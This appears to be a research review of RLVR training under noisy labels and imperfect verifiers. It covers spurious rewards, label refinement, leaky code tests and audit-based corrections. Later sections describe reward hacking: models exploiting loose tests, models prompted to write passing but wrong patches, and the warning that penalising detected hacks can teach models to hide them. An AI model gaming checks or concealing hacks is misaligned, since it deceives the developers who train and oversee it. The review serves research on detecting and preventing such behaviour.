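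Much of CARE's advantage seems to come from dropping unreliable problems. The other methods did better when they trained only on the labels they had bought than when they also used the pseudo-labels. CARE still beat most of them, so its choice of labels and its use of reliable pseudo-labels probably helped too. CARE took about 8% longer to train than the random baseline when neither used its dropped problems. But the researchers chose by hand what share of pseudo-labels to keep for each model, and their largest model had 8 billion parameters.

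### Small test sets and external checks

Defenders of label-free training can point out that a developer can stop before the model collapses, and may only want to improve it on a small, fixed set of questions. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, both the self-assigned reward and the true reward rose and then levelled off. Accuracy also improved on AIME 2024, which wasn't in the training set. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, ordinary TTRL raised average accuracy for all three models, with Qwen2.5-7B rising from 36.3% to 42.3%.

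These gains make small test sets the best case for majority voting as a reward. But the model can improve on average while becoming more certain of its mistakes, so not every answer on such a set becomes more reliable. On a small set, agreement among the model's answers is a much weaker sign of correctness after training than before.

A second defence is to base the reward on a check that doesn't depend on the model's confidence, such as a test suite or proof checker. For many tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He and colleagues argue that such external rewards can improve a model beyond the limit set by its existing beliefs, because they can favour a rare correct answer over a common wrong one.

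Their own experiment is an intermediate case. They trained models on Countdown, which asks for an expression that combines given numbers to equal a target. The model wrote the expressions and then checked them itself, using a prompt that listed the rules. The accuracy of these checks fell around step 200 as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true reward kept rising. Accuracy ended well above that of a model rewarded for confidence.

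The result depended on how well the model could follow the checking instructions. An instruction-tuned 1.7B model improved from just over 60% to more than 80% and worked with either of two checking prompts, while the base version learned with only one of them. On a task without an automatic test, a developer would need some reference answers to find out which prompt worked.

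## How much wrong labels harm, and whether selection removes them

Buying reference answers helps only if the answers are right, but *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that RLVR hardly needs correct answers. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct reference answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, from 49.4%. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1 points, and deciding each reward by coin flip raised it by 21.4.

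The team labeled each training problem with the model's own majority-vote answer and kept only the problems where that answer was wrong, so every label was an answer the model was likely to give. They suggested two reasons such labels might help. Many are close to the right answer, so the reasoning that leads to them is largely sound. Also, a rollout can match a label only if the grading program can read its final answer, so the reward is partly for format. Rewarding any boxed answer, right or wrong, raised the score by 13.8 points.

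Their broader explanation is that RLVR, at the scale of open research, mostly brings out abilities the model learned in pretraining. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 35% of the others. Training with bad rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points.

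Coin flips carry no information, so Shao and colleagues looked for the cause of the gain in clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, further rewards have no effect once a token's probability is 20% above its old value, and further penalties have no effect once it is 20% below. A token that starts at 85% can never reach the upper limit, which would be 102%, so clipping can block penalties for it but not rewards, which biases its probability upward. Random rewards therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. Without clipping, the average gain largely disappeared, and individual runs improved or worsened by chance.

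Other papers dispute this account. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds the clipping effect too small for a model to learn anything from it, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to memorised benchmark answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasises the starting model and the prompt. It reports that training an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens gave very different results depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the strings.

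The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RLVR papers, including this one, with official or standardised evaluations. They argue that low starting scores inflated the gains. Slides for a talk on *Spurious Rewards* (2025) support this concern. Adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training on coin flips.

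Llama and OLMo models gained little from the bad rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, the imperfect rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewards based on correct answers did clearly better. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* says that large gains on Qwen may not reflect real improvements in capability.

### Rechecking the wrong labels

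Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined whether the labels in Shao and colleagues' wrong-label dataset were wrong. They checked 20 at random and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several right answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognise the right answer in a different form. Zhu and Kang then rechecked the whole dataset.

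1. GPT-5 Pro listed every right answer it could find for each problem.
2. A program compared the supposedly wrong label with this list.
3. GPT-5 looked for matches that the program had missed.
4. The researchers inspected 100 of GPT-5's judgements by hand, added the errors they found to its instructions and repeated the check on a new sample. The final 100 contained no errors, which puts the true error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

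This removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems. The recheck may still have missed some correct labels, even though the final sample was clean. If only 16.4% of the labels had been correct, a random sample of 20 would have included 8 or more correct labels about 1% of the time.

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong labels and compared it with the same model trained on correct ones. The model trained on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for boxing its answers. It beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but scored up to 6.1 points lower when each had several. Training with random whole numbers as reference answers lowered the model's starting score by 6.7 to 27.8 points.

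They also mixed correct and wrong labels in different proportions. The average loss grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. On its own, a 1.5-point loss could be due to chance, but the steady rise makes that less likely.

Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings invalid because the data contained correct labels. Those labels may explain only part of the difference between the results. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, training on wrong labels instead of correct ones lowered the MATH-500 score by 5 points, compared with 9 in the new experiment. If the loss grows in proportion to the share of wrong labels, having 16% correct labels would reduce it by only about 1.5 points. The reduction could be larger if the first few correct labels help most, which is plausible because models can gain a lot from training on a single problem.

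### Errors made by people

Labels generated by a model may not resemble the mistakes in real datasets, so Zhu and Kang also studied Text2SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query. They took 600 random training items from BIRD, a widely used dataset with queries written by people. One researcher proposed a correction for each faulty item, a second checked it, and another settled disagreements. They corrected 372 items, or 62%.

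They then trained five models on the original items and on the corrected ones. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and two Qwen models, and ranged from 32 to 685 billion parameters. On a corrected test set, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original items than after training on the corrected ones. This is the strongest evidence here that wrong labels matter in practice, because the errors are real and the effect appears in several model families.

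The comparison measures the benefit of correcting labels, not of selecting data. A perfect filter would have kept only the 228 items that needed no correction. Training on those items alone would have shown how much selection could reduce the harm from wrong labels.

### Random errors and repeated errors

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in RLVR rewards and argue that most of the conflicting results concern different kinds of error. Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, whatever the question. The average reward is then 1 − b for right answers and a for wrong ones, a difference of

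J = 1 − a − b.

If the verifier reverses 40% of its decisions at random, J is 0.2. Right answers still get higher rewards on average than wrong ones, so the model learns in the right direction but more slowly. At 50%, J is zero and right and wrong answers get the same reward on average, so the model can't learn from the rewards which answers are right.

The review describes an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though J was 0.4, so tolerance of random errors also depends on the model.

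A wrong reference answer always rewards the same wrong answer, so the model can learn to produce it, whereas reversing the rewards favours every wrong answer to a question equally. If the wrong label is a mistake the model already tends to make, training reinforces it from the start. Zhu and Kang's model earned 149% more reward on average from wrong labels than from correct ones.

This distinction doesn't explain every disagreement. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also replaced reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels. Llama models degraded in both subjects once half of the labels were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph problems.

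Part of the conflict comes from what each team measured. Rahman and colleagues stress that the models still improved, while Zhu and Kang stress how far they fell short of models trained on correct labels, and both can be true of the same model. Rahman and colleagues also began with problems that the model had solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so it could already solve each one some of the time.

For Llama in mathematics, the training reward curves were nearly identical whatever the share of wrong labels, so a developer who watched only the training reward would not have noticed a problem. After further pretraining on mathematics and fine-tuning on worked reasoning, Llama 3.2 3B did improve with 70% wrong labels, which suggests that preparation matters more than the model family. But there is still little evidence from models other than Qwen. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a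 model, 44 used a Qwen model.

### How a wrong label can look like a useful prompt

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, but the answer key lists 14. Whether a pass-rate filter keeps the problem depends on how often the model answers 14.

| Answers in 8 rollouts | Measured pass rate | How the prompt looks | What training on it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 six times, other wrong answers twice | 0% | Too hard | Nothing |
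| 12 five times, 14 three times | 37.5% | About right | Pushes the model toward 14 |
| 12 once, 14 seven times | 87.5% | Nearly mastered | Pushes the model further toward 14 |

In the first row, the model usually solves the problem, but the prompt looks impossible, so a filter drops it. The only harm is the loss of a sound question. In the second row, a filter that keeps pass rates from 20% to 80% keeps the prompt. If training then raises the measured pass rate to 87.5%, a method based on rising rewards will also count the prompt as a success. TrajVal would give it a score of 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.31.

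A filter can therefore lower or raise the share of wrong labels in a dataset. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts have wrong reference answers, and the filter keeps half of the other 900. If the model never produces the wrong answers, the filter removes all 100 faulty prompts. If the model sometimes produces 80 of them, the filter may keep all 80, and the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 15%. A model is more likely to produce a wrong answer that came from a similar model or a common human mistake than one that came from a misprint.

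Dynamic sampling has the same weakness, because it checks only whether a group contains both accepted and rejected answers. Zhu and Kang tested five variants of GRPO, two with dynamic sampling, on data with half of the labels wrong. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all fell 3.1 to 7.3 points short of ordinary GRPO trained on correct labels. The GradAlign experiments covered random rewards but not fixed wrong answers.

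Sound prompts can also look too hard when the checking program rejects correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct, mostly written in a different language, format or notation. A developer who discards every prompt with a pass rate of zero will also lose some of these sound prompts.

### Correcting labels during training

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong label inactive if the model never produces it and active if it sometimes does. They noticed that early in training, the model's majority answers improved at a similar rate on problems with correct and wrong labels. What the model learned from the correctly labelled problems carried over to the others. With half the labels wrong, the majority answer became correct on more than 60% of problems, so it was more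 reliable than the labels.

Their method, online label refinement, uses this early period to replace suspect labels. It trains on the given labels for the first few passes through the data and records each problem's majority answer and that answer's share of the rollouts. It then replaces the label with the majority answer if two conditions hold:

- The majority share has been rising, with a fitted slope above a threshold (0.05 per pass worked best on most tests).
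- The current majority answer is also the one that has won most often so far.

If the majority share over five passes is 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 out of 8, the slope is 0.0875 per pass. If the same answer was the most common in every pass, it becomes the new label. A problem whose majority share stays flat keeps its original label, even if the majority is large.

The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent, after training on 800 problems. The untrained model scored 24.8%.

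| Wrong labels | Inactive: GRPO | Inactive: with refinement | Active: GRPO | Active: with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Refinement helped in every case, but how much it helped is uncertain. With active labels, it did better when 50% were wrong than when 30% were, which suggests that chance shifts these figures by several points. With 4,000 problems and half of the labels wrong, refinement added 3.6 points for active labels and 5.6 for inactive ones.

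When half the labels were wrong, training on majority votes instead of the labels gave 36.9%, slightly better than ordinary GRPO with either kind of wrong label. Labels with that many errors may be no more useful than having no labels, unless the developer can find the errors.

A standard method from supervised learning selects the samples with the lowest training loss, on the assumption that their labels are the most likely to be correct. With half of the labels wrong and active, it lowered accuracy from 35.5% to 18.1%, while random selection gave 34.8%. In RLVR, a low loss often means only that every rollout received the same reward, so the method selects prompts from which the model can learn little.

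Yang and colleagues give a theoretical account of when a model should come to favour the right answer over a wrong label. The right answer must start out more probable than the wrong label, updates on correctly labelled problems must help with the mislabelled ones, and the share of wrong labels must stay below a limit. If correct and wrong labels have equally strong effects on training, the limit is γ/(1 + γ), where γ measures how much learning carries over between problems. The limit is therefore 50% when γ is 1 and 33% when γ is 0.5.

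The method also needs several passes through the data before it can measure a trend, which is impractical for a pool of millions of problems. And it can't correct a wrong label that matches the majority answer, which can happen when the model has already learned to give that answer.

The test with active labels may have been easier than a real dataset in one respect, because the label for a problem could change between passes. Yang and colleagues created those labels during training from wrong answers that the model had just produced. A faulty answer key repeats the same mistake each time, which gives the model a better chance to learn it. Yang and colleagues have since built the method into DE-Venus, which applies corrections between training rounds and records each change for a developer to review.

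Another approach leaves the labels unchanged and adjusts the update for a known error rate. This can work when the verifier's errors are unrelated to the question. In one experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, where the verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats, the adjustment raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. But an overall error rate doesn't identify which labels are wrong, and the adjustment failed on Zhu and Kang's mathematics data even when they supplied the true rate. It also gave no consistent benefit on the database queries.

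Rechecking the labels was the only remedy Gupta and Joshi found to work for wrong reference answers. A developer who can't check them all could start with prompts where most rollouts agree on an answer that differs from the reference answer. This would catch the first two rows of the example above, but not the third, where most rollouts give the same wrong answer as the reference.

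## Tasks whose checks reward wrong answers

A verifier can reward a wrong answer even when the reference answer is right, for example if the answer has two numbers and the verifier compares only the first. Similarly, a program can pass every test and still fail on inputs the tests leave out. As the model learns to repeat an error that the check accepts, its pass rate rises and its rollouts agree more, so the usual signals improve while the model gets worse at the task.

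### When accepted errors spread

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) divides a model's answers into correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, and assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer. Let p be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are errors. The average reward is p, but the share of correct answers is p(1 − q).

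Both p and q can rise at once. If p goes from 50% to 80% while q goes from 20% to 60%, the average reward rises by 30 points, but the share of correct answers falls from 40% to 32%. In general, correctness falls when

p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p).

The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more answers overall.

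Whether q rises depends on how an update affects each group. Let s_C, s_E and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward in very small steps, q rises if and only if

(s_E − s_C) · (s_C − s_N) + q‖s_E − s_C‖² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive when learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. Suppose correct programs tend to be shorter than rejected ones, and accepted errors are shorter still because they skip the unusual cases. Learning to write shorter programs then raises the probability of accepted errors the most. The second term is never negative, and for given gradients it grows with q, so errors that are already common are reinforced more strongly. If leakage is negative and larger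 in magnitude than the second term, q falls.

The simplest case is a single prompt with one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, each with its own parameter. In this case, q rises exactly when the accepted error is more likely than the correct answer. Suppose the model starts with a 10% chance of giving the correct answer, 20% for the accepted error and 70% for the rejected answer. From there, the equations give these values.

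| Pass rate | Correct answer | Accepted error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 20% |
| 76% | 17% | 59% |
| 90% | 15% | 75% |
| 99% | 7% | 92% |

A developer who checked correctness early in this run would see it improving. It starts to decline only after the pass rate exceeds about 75%.

Real models share parameters across answers, so they may not follow this rule. Moya and colleagues also simulated contextual bandits, which are one-step decision problems. When half of the answers accepted at the start were errors, correctness fell throughout. When 30% were errors, correctness rose and then fell, even though correct answers were more common at first. When 10% were errors, both correctness and reward improved.

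### Why the training record can't reveal them

Training uses the verifier's decisions, not whether the answers are actually correct. Two runs with the same model, prompts, verifier and random choices will therefore be identical, even if every accepted answer is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. Both runs produce the same rollouts, rewards and update in the first step, so they start the second step with the same model, and the same holds for every later step.

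Any number computed from one run is therefore the same in the other, including the pass rate, the gradient, the model's confidence and the agreement among its rollouts. An alarm based on these numbers goes off in both runs or in neither. Logging more detail or sampling more rollouts for the same verifier to score doesn't help.

Moya and colleagues also prove that even a developer who knows some accepted answers are wrong can't reliably identify them from the record, and that no correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct answers. The record would look the same if the correct answers and the errors swapped places, and an update that helped in one case would do harm in the other. A penalty for moving away from the starting model has the same limitation.

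These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every task, but some warning signs can still be useful. A developer who knows what a program should do can read an accepted solution and see that it is wrong. Unusually short answers might also be suspicious if experience with similar tasks has linked them to errors. In both cases the developer uses knowledge that the verifier didn't supply.

Moya and colleagues don't discuss data selection, but their result implies that pass-rate filtering can keep tasks the model can't solve if their checks are too loose. Suppose a model can't solve a task, but half of its rollouts pass because the verifier accepts an error. The task then looks ideal for training, just as a prompt with a wrong reference answer can. With a stricter verifier, the pass rate would be zero and most filters would drop the task.

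In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on short programming tasks. Some tasks were fully leaky, meaning that every solution from the untrained model that passed the reward tests failed a stronger set of tests. During training, 76.8% of the groups on these tasks had mixed rewards, so dynamic sampling would have kept most of them. Only 14.9% of those mixed groups contained a solution that passed the stronger tests, compared with 98.8% of mixed groups on tasks with no measured leak.

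### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues use "audit" to mean a check, such as a person's review or a more thorough test, that establishes whether an accepted answer is correct. The obvious use of audits, lowering the probability of the errors they find, can also suppress correct answers, because the same parameters produce both.

Their method, projected audit correction, changes the update in three steps.

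1. It computes the direction that would most quickly make the audited errors less likely.
2. It removes the part of that direction that would change the pass rate.
3. It adds what remains to the ordinary reward update.

The pass rate is the share of correct answers plus the share of accepted errors. If the correction doesn't change the pass rate, the share of correct answers rises by as much as the share of accepted errors falls. For example, a small correction that lowers the share of accepted errors by 2 points raises the share of correct answers by 2 points.

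A developer can audit a random sample of accepted answers instead of all of them. If the sample is a quarter of the answers, counting each error four times gives a correction that is right on average but noisier in any single batch.

The team tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, with a task of replacing a sequence of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepted and 40% answers it rejected. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the team audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

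The result with a quarter of the audits is the more useful one, because a developer who can audit every accepted answer could use the audit as the verifier. The task was also favourable because the model often made the same kind of mistake from the start, so even a few audits would have found many examples. Rare or varied errors would need more audits. The theoretical guarantee applies only to the current policy, and it depends on audits that are accurate and keep finding the remaining kinds of error.

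Audits could also improve selection without changing the update. A developer could check a few accepted rollouts per task and set aside the tasks where any are wrong. If half of a task's accepted rollouts are wrong, checking three gives an 88% chance of finding an error, but the chance falls to 27% if only a tenth are wrong.

### How often code tests accept wrong patches

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how loose the tests are on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In each task, a model must fix a reported issue in a real software project, and the fix, called a patch, succeeds if it passes the project's tests. Rajan asked a model to write patches that would pass without solving the issue, then compared every passing patch with the reference fix, first by text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs.

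| Model writing the patches | Tasks where a passing patch behaved differently from the reference | Tasks where it differed on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

In the first two rows, the model saw the first 30 lines of the reference fix. A patch that behaves differently from the reference may still be a valid solution, so the last column is the safer measure. Given the same prompt, the stronger model found more than twice as many loose tasks as the weaker one. A low rate therefore does not rule out loose tasks that another model could find, and developers who train a more capable model would need to repeat the audit.

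Sonnet 4 seemed to have succeeded on 14 tasks, but on three of them it had passed only with the reference fix itself. Without comparing patches with the reference, the 22.4% would have been 28.6%.

These rates measure what the tests let through when a model tries to cheat. To find out how often wrong patches end up in training data, Rajan examined the agent runs used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers had kept only runs whose patches passed the tests. Rajan checked 873 runs whose patches were not identical to the reference. In 19.4% of them, the patch gave a different result from the reference on a case that the issue describes, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. When a second model reviewed the same differences, both models called 6.4% wrong, and at least one called 10.5% wrong. No person labelled any of the cases, so the two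 models could have missed the same errors.

The same method found wrong fixes in 5.4% of 485 runs from another training set, R2E-Gym, and in at least 2.3% of 384 runs from a newer one, Open-SWE-Traces. The first two sets were for supervised fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning with the same tests would have rewarded these patches too.

Estimates for finished models vary much more, and the true rate is still unknown. On DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, Rajan confirmed 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that had passed, or 0.9%. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two audits covered different models and attempts, and Rajan required both a difference on a stated requirement, shown by running the code, and three model verdicts.

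Pass rates are little help in finding loose tests. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, pass rates were 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arose because Sonnet 5.5 could exploit only tasks it could pass. Among the tasks it could pass, the exploitable ones still had somewhat higher pass rates, but Rajan could show this only by pooling three rounds of attacks.

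Tests that accept wrong patches are easier to find than to fix. Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block the wrong patches, but 61.9% of the 105 new tests with a clear result rejected the reference fix. In a run that didn't filter out such tests, a judging model classified 7 of 8 tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

A later version of the pipeline ran each new test and kept it only if the reference passed and the wrong patch failed. It produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes. Language models can evidently write useful repairs, but running a repair is a much more reliable check than asking the model whether it works.

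### A direct test of the harm

These rates don't measure how much loose tests harm a model trained on them. Zhang tested this in a preregistered experiment, fixing the main analysis and the standard for success before seeing the results. Zhang used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Rewards for one version came from the original tests, about three per task, and rewards for the other came from a separate set of about 105 generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang trained each version with five seeds, for 400 steps per run.

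On 292 held-out tasks scored with the stronger tests, the model trained on the stronger tests finished 0.20 points ahead of the model trained on the original tests. The upper limit of the estimate was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Two other small models also stayed within this margin. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but this had no visible effect on the held-out scores.

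This is good evidence that some loose tests do little damage, although the gains from training were too small for much damage to show. Training raised held-out scores by only about 2 to 3 points on MBPP problems and less than 2 on the other benchmark. A loss of 0.75 points would have been about a third of the average gain. A larger model or a longer run might learn to exploit tests that these models passed only by accident.

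Wrong solutions also accounted for only about 4% of the rewards, and their share didn't grow during training. Of the solutions rewarded for passing the original tests, 8.8% failed the stronger ones. Zhang checked all 2,821 of these and found that about 48% were truly wrong, while the rest failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or time limits.

Zhang's result may therefore be compatible with the collapse to 2.2% correct in Moya and colleagues' experiment. In the digit task, accepted errors were as common as correct answers at the start, and the same shortcut worked on every prompt. Accepted errors in Zhang's experiment were rare and varied. On the task that supplied the most persistent wrong solutions, all 55 of those solutions were different programs, and the untrained models already made most of the same kinds of mistake. When the rewarded mistakes on different tasks are unrelated,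 training has little shared behavior to reinforce. The danger is probably greatest when one shortcut works across many tasks and the model already uses it fairly often.

Zhang also proposes a way to find leaky tasks before training. The model writes 16 solutions per task, and the task's leakiness is the fraction of those passing the original tests that fail the stronger ones. This score predicted which tasks would reward wrong solutions during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks with leakiness above zero, 45.9% of rewarded rollouts failed the stronger tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

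A developer who has stronger tests could also train on them directly, so the audit is most useful when those tests take too long to run on every rollout. It is least reliable on hard tasks, where it has the least data, and developers who select for difficulty would be relying on it for those tasks. The audit found no leak in one task only because just one of the 16 solutions had passed the original tests, and more than half of that task's rewarded rollouts later failed the stronger tests.

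### Choosing prompts and screening environments

Developers who know that loopholes remain can still choose training prompts that make the model slower to exploit them. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict, before a run starts, the onset of reward hacking, which they define as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. Their experiments used programming problems with a known loophole.

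SimHack simulates training without running the language model. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It draws simulated rollouts from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities for every prompt, because rewarding a hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. It learns the size of these effects from a few real training runs.

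The team fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes not used in the fitting. The median error was 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Estimating the onset from five real runs of each recipe had a larger error, 23.5%, because runs of the same recipe varied so much.

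A model's starting rate of hacking was not enough to predict when hacking would reach 50%, since some models that hacked more at first took longer to get there. Hacking tended to set in earlier when training started with easy problems. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end, where correct answers are too rare to compete with hacks.

More rollouts per prompt also made hacking start earlier. A hack with a 1% chance per rollout has a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 16 rollouts and a 47% chance in 64. Larger groups help a model find rare correct answers for the same reason, so a developer can't get this benefit without also making rare hacks more likely to appear.

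The team used the simulator to pick four promising prompt orders and tested them in real training. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four baseline orders, and accuracy without hacking was a relative 4.7% higher. The size of the delay depends on the baselines, which included an easy-first order and one that put hack-prone prompts early. The accuracy gain may partly reflect longer training, because the team measured accuracy before hacking began, which happened later with the chosen orders. SimHack also ranks prompts by how strongly a rewarded hack on each would spread to the others, so developers can inspect the highest-ranked prompts first.

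SimHack is still limited by what the training record can show. Labeling the rollouts in its reference runs requires a hack detector and tests that a model can't pass by using the loophole. It can therefore forecast the spread of a known kind of hack, but not one that the detector misses.

In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi takes a more direct approach and tries to remove the loopholes. An agent attempts each coding task four times. A second agent works out what a correct solution requires, reads the attempts and compares its own verdicts with the rewards. It flags passing solutions that look wrong and failing solutions that look right. When a task has a reference patch, the developers also run the tests eight times to check that the results don't change by chance.

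Another agent then searched the environments for ways to earn reward without doing the task. The developers fixed what it found and ran it again. Each round tended to expose new weaknesses, and they repeated the process until the agent found none in any environment. Rajan's results suggest some caution about stopping there, since a stronger model might have found more exploits.

The developers also audit rollouts regularly during training to find new shortcuts, and they set a rollout's reward to zero when a grading agent confirms that it is a hack. The logged share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout. Deng and colleagues warn that penalising detected hacks can teach a model to hide them. The logged share would also be low if that happened. An audit whose results never affect the reward gives better evidence, because training doesn't directly reward the model for evading it.

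Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a content safety screen and still make a model misaligned.
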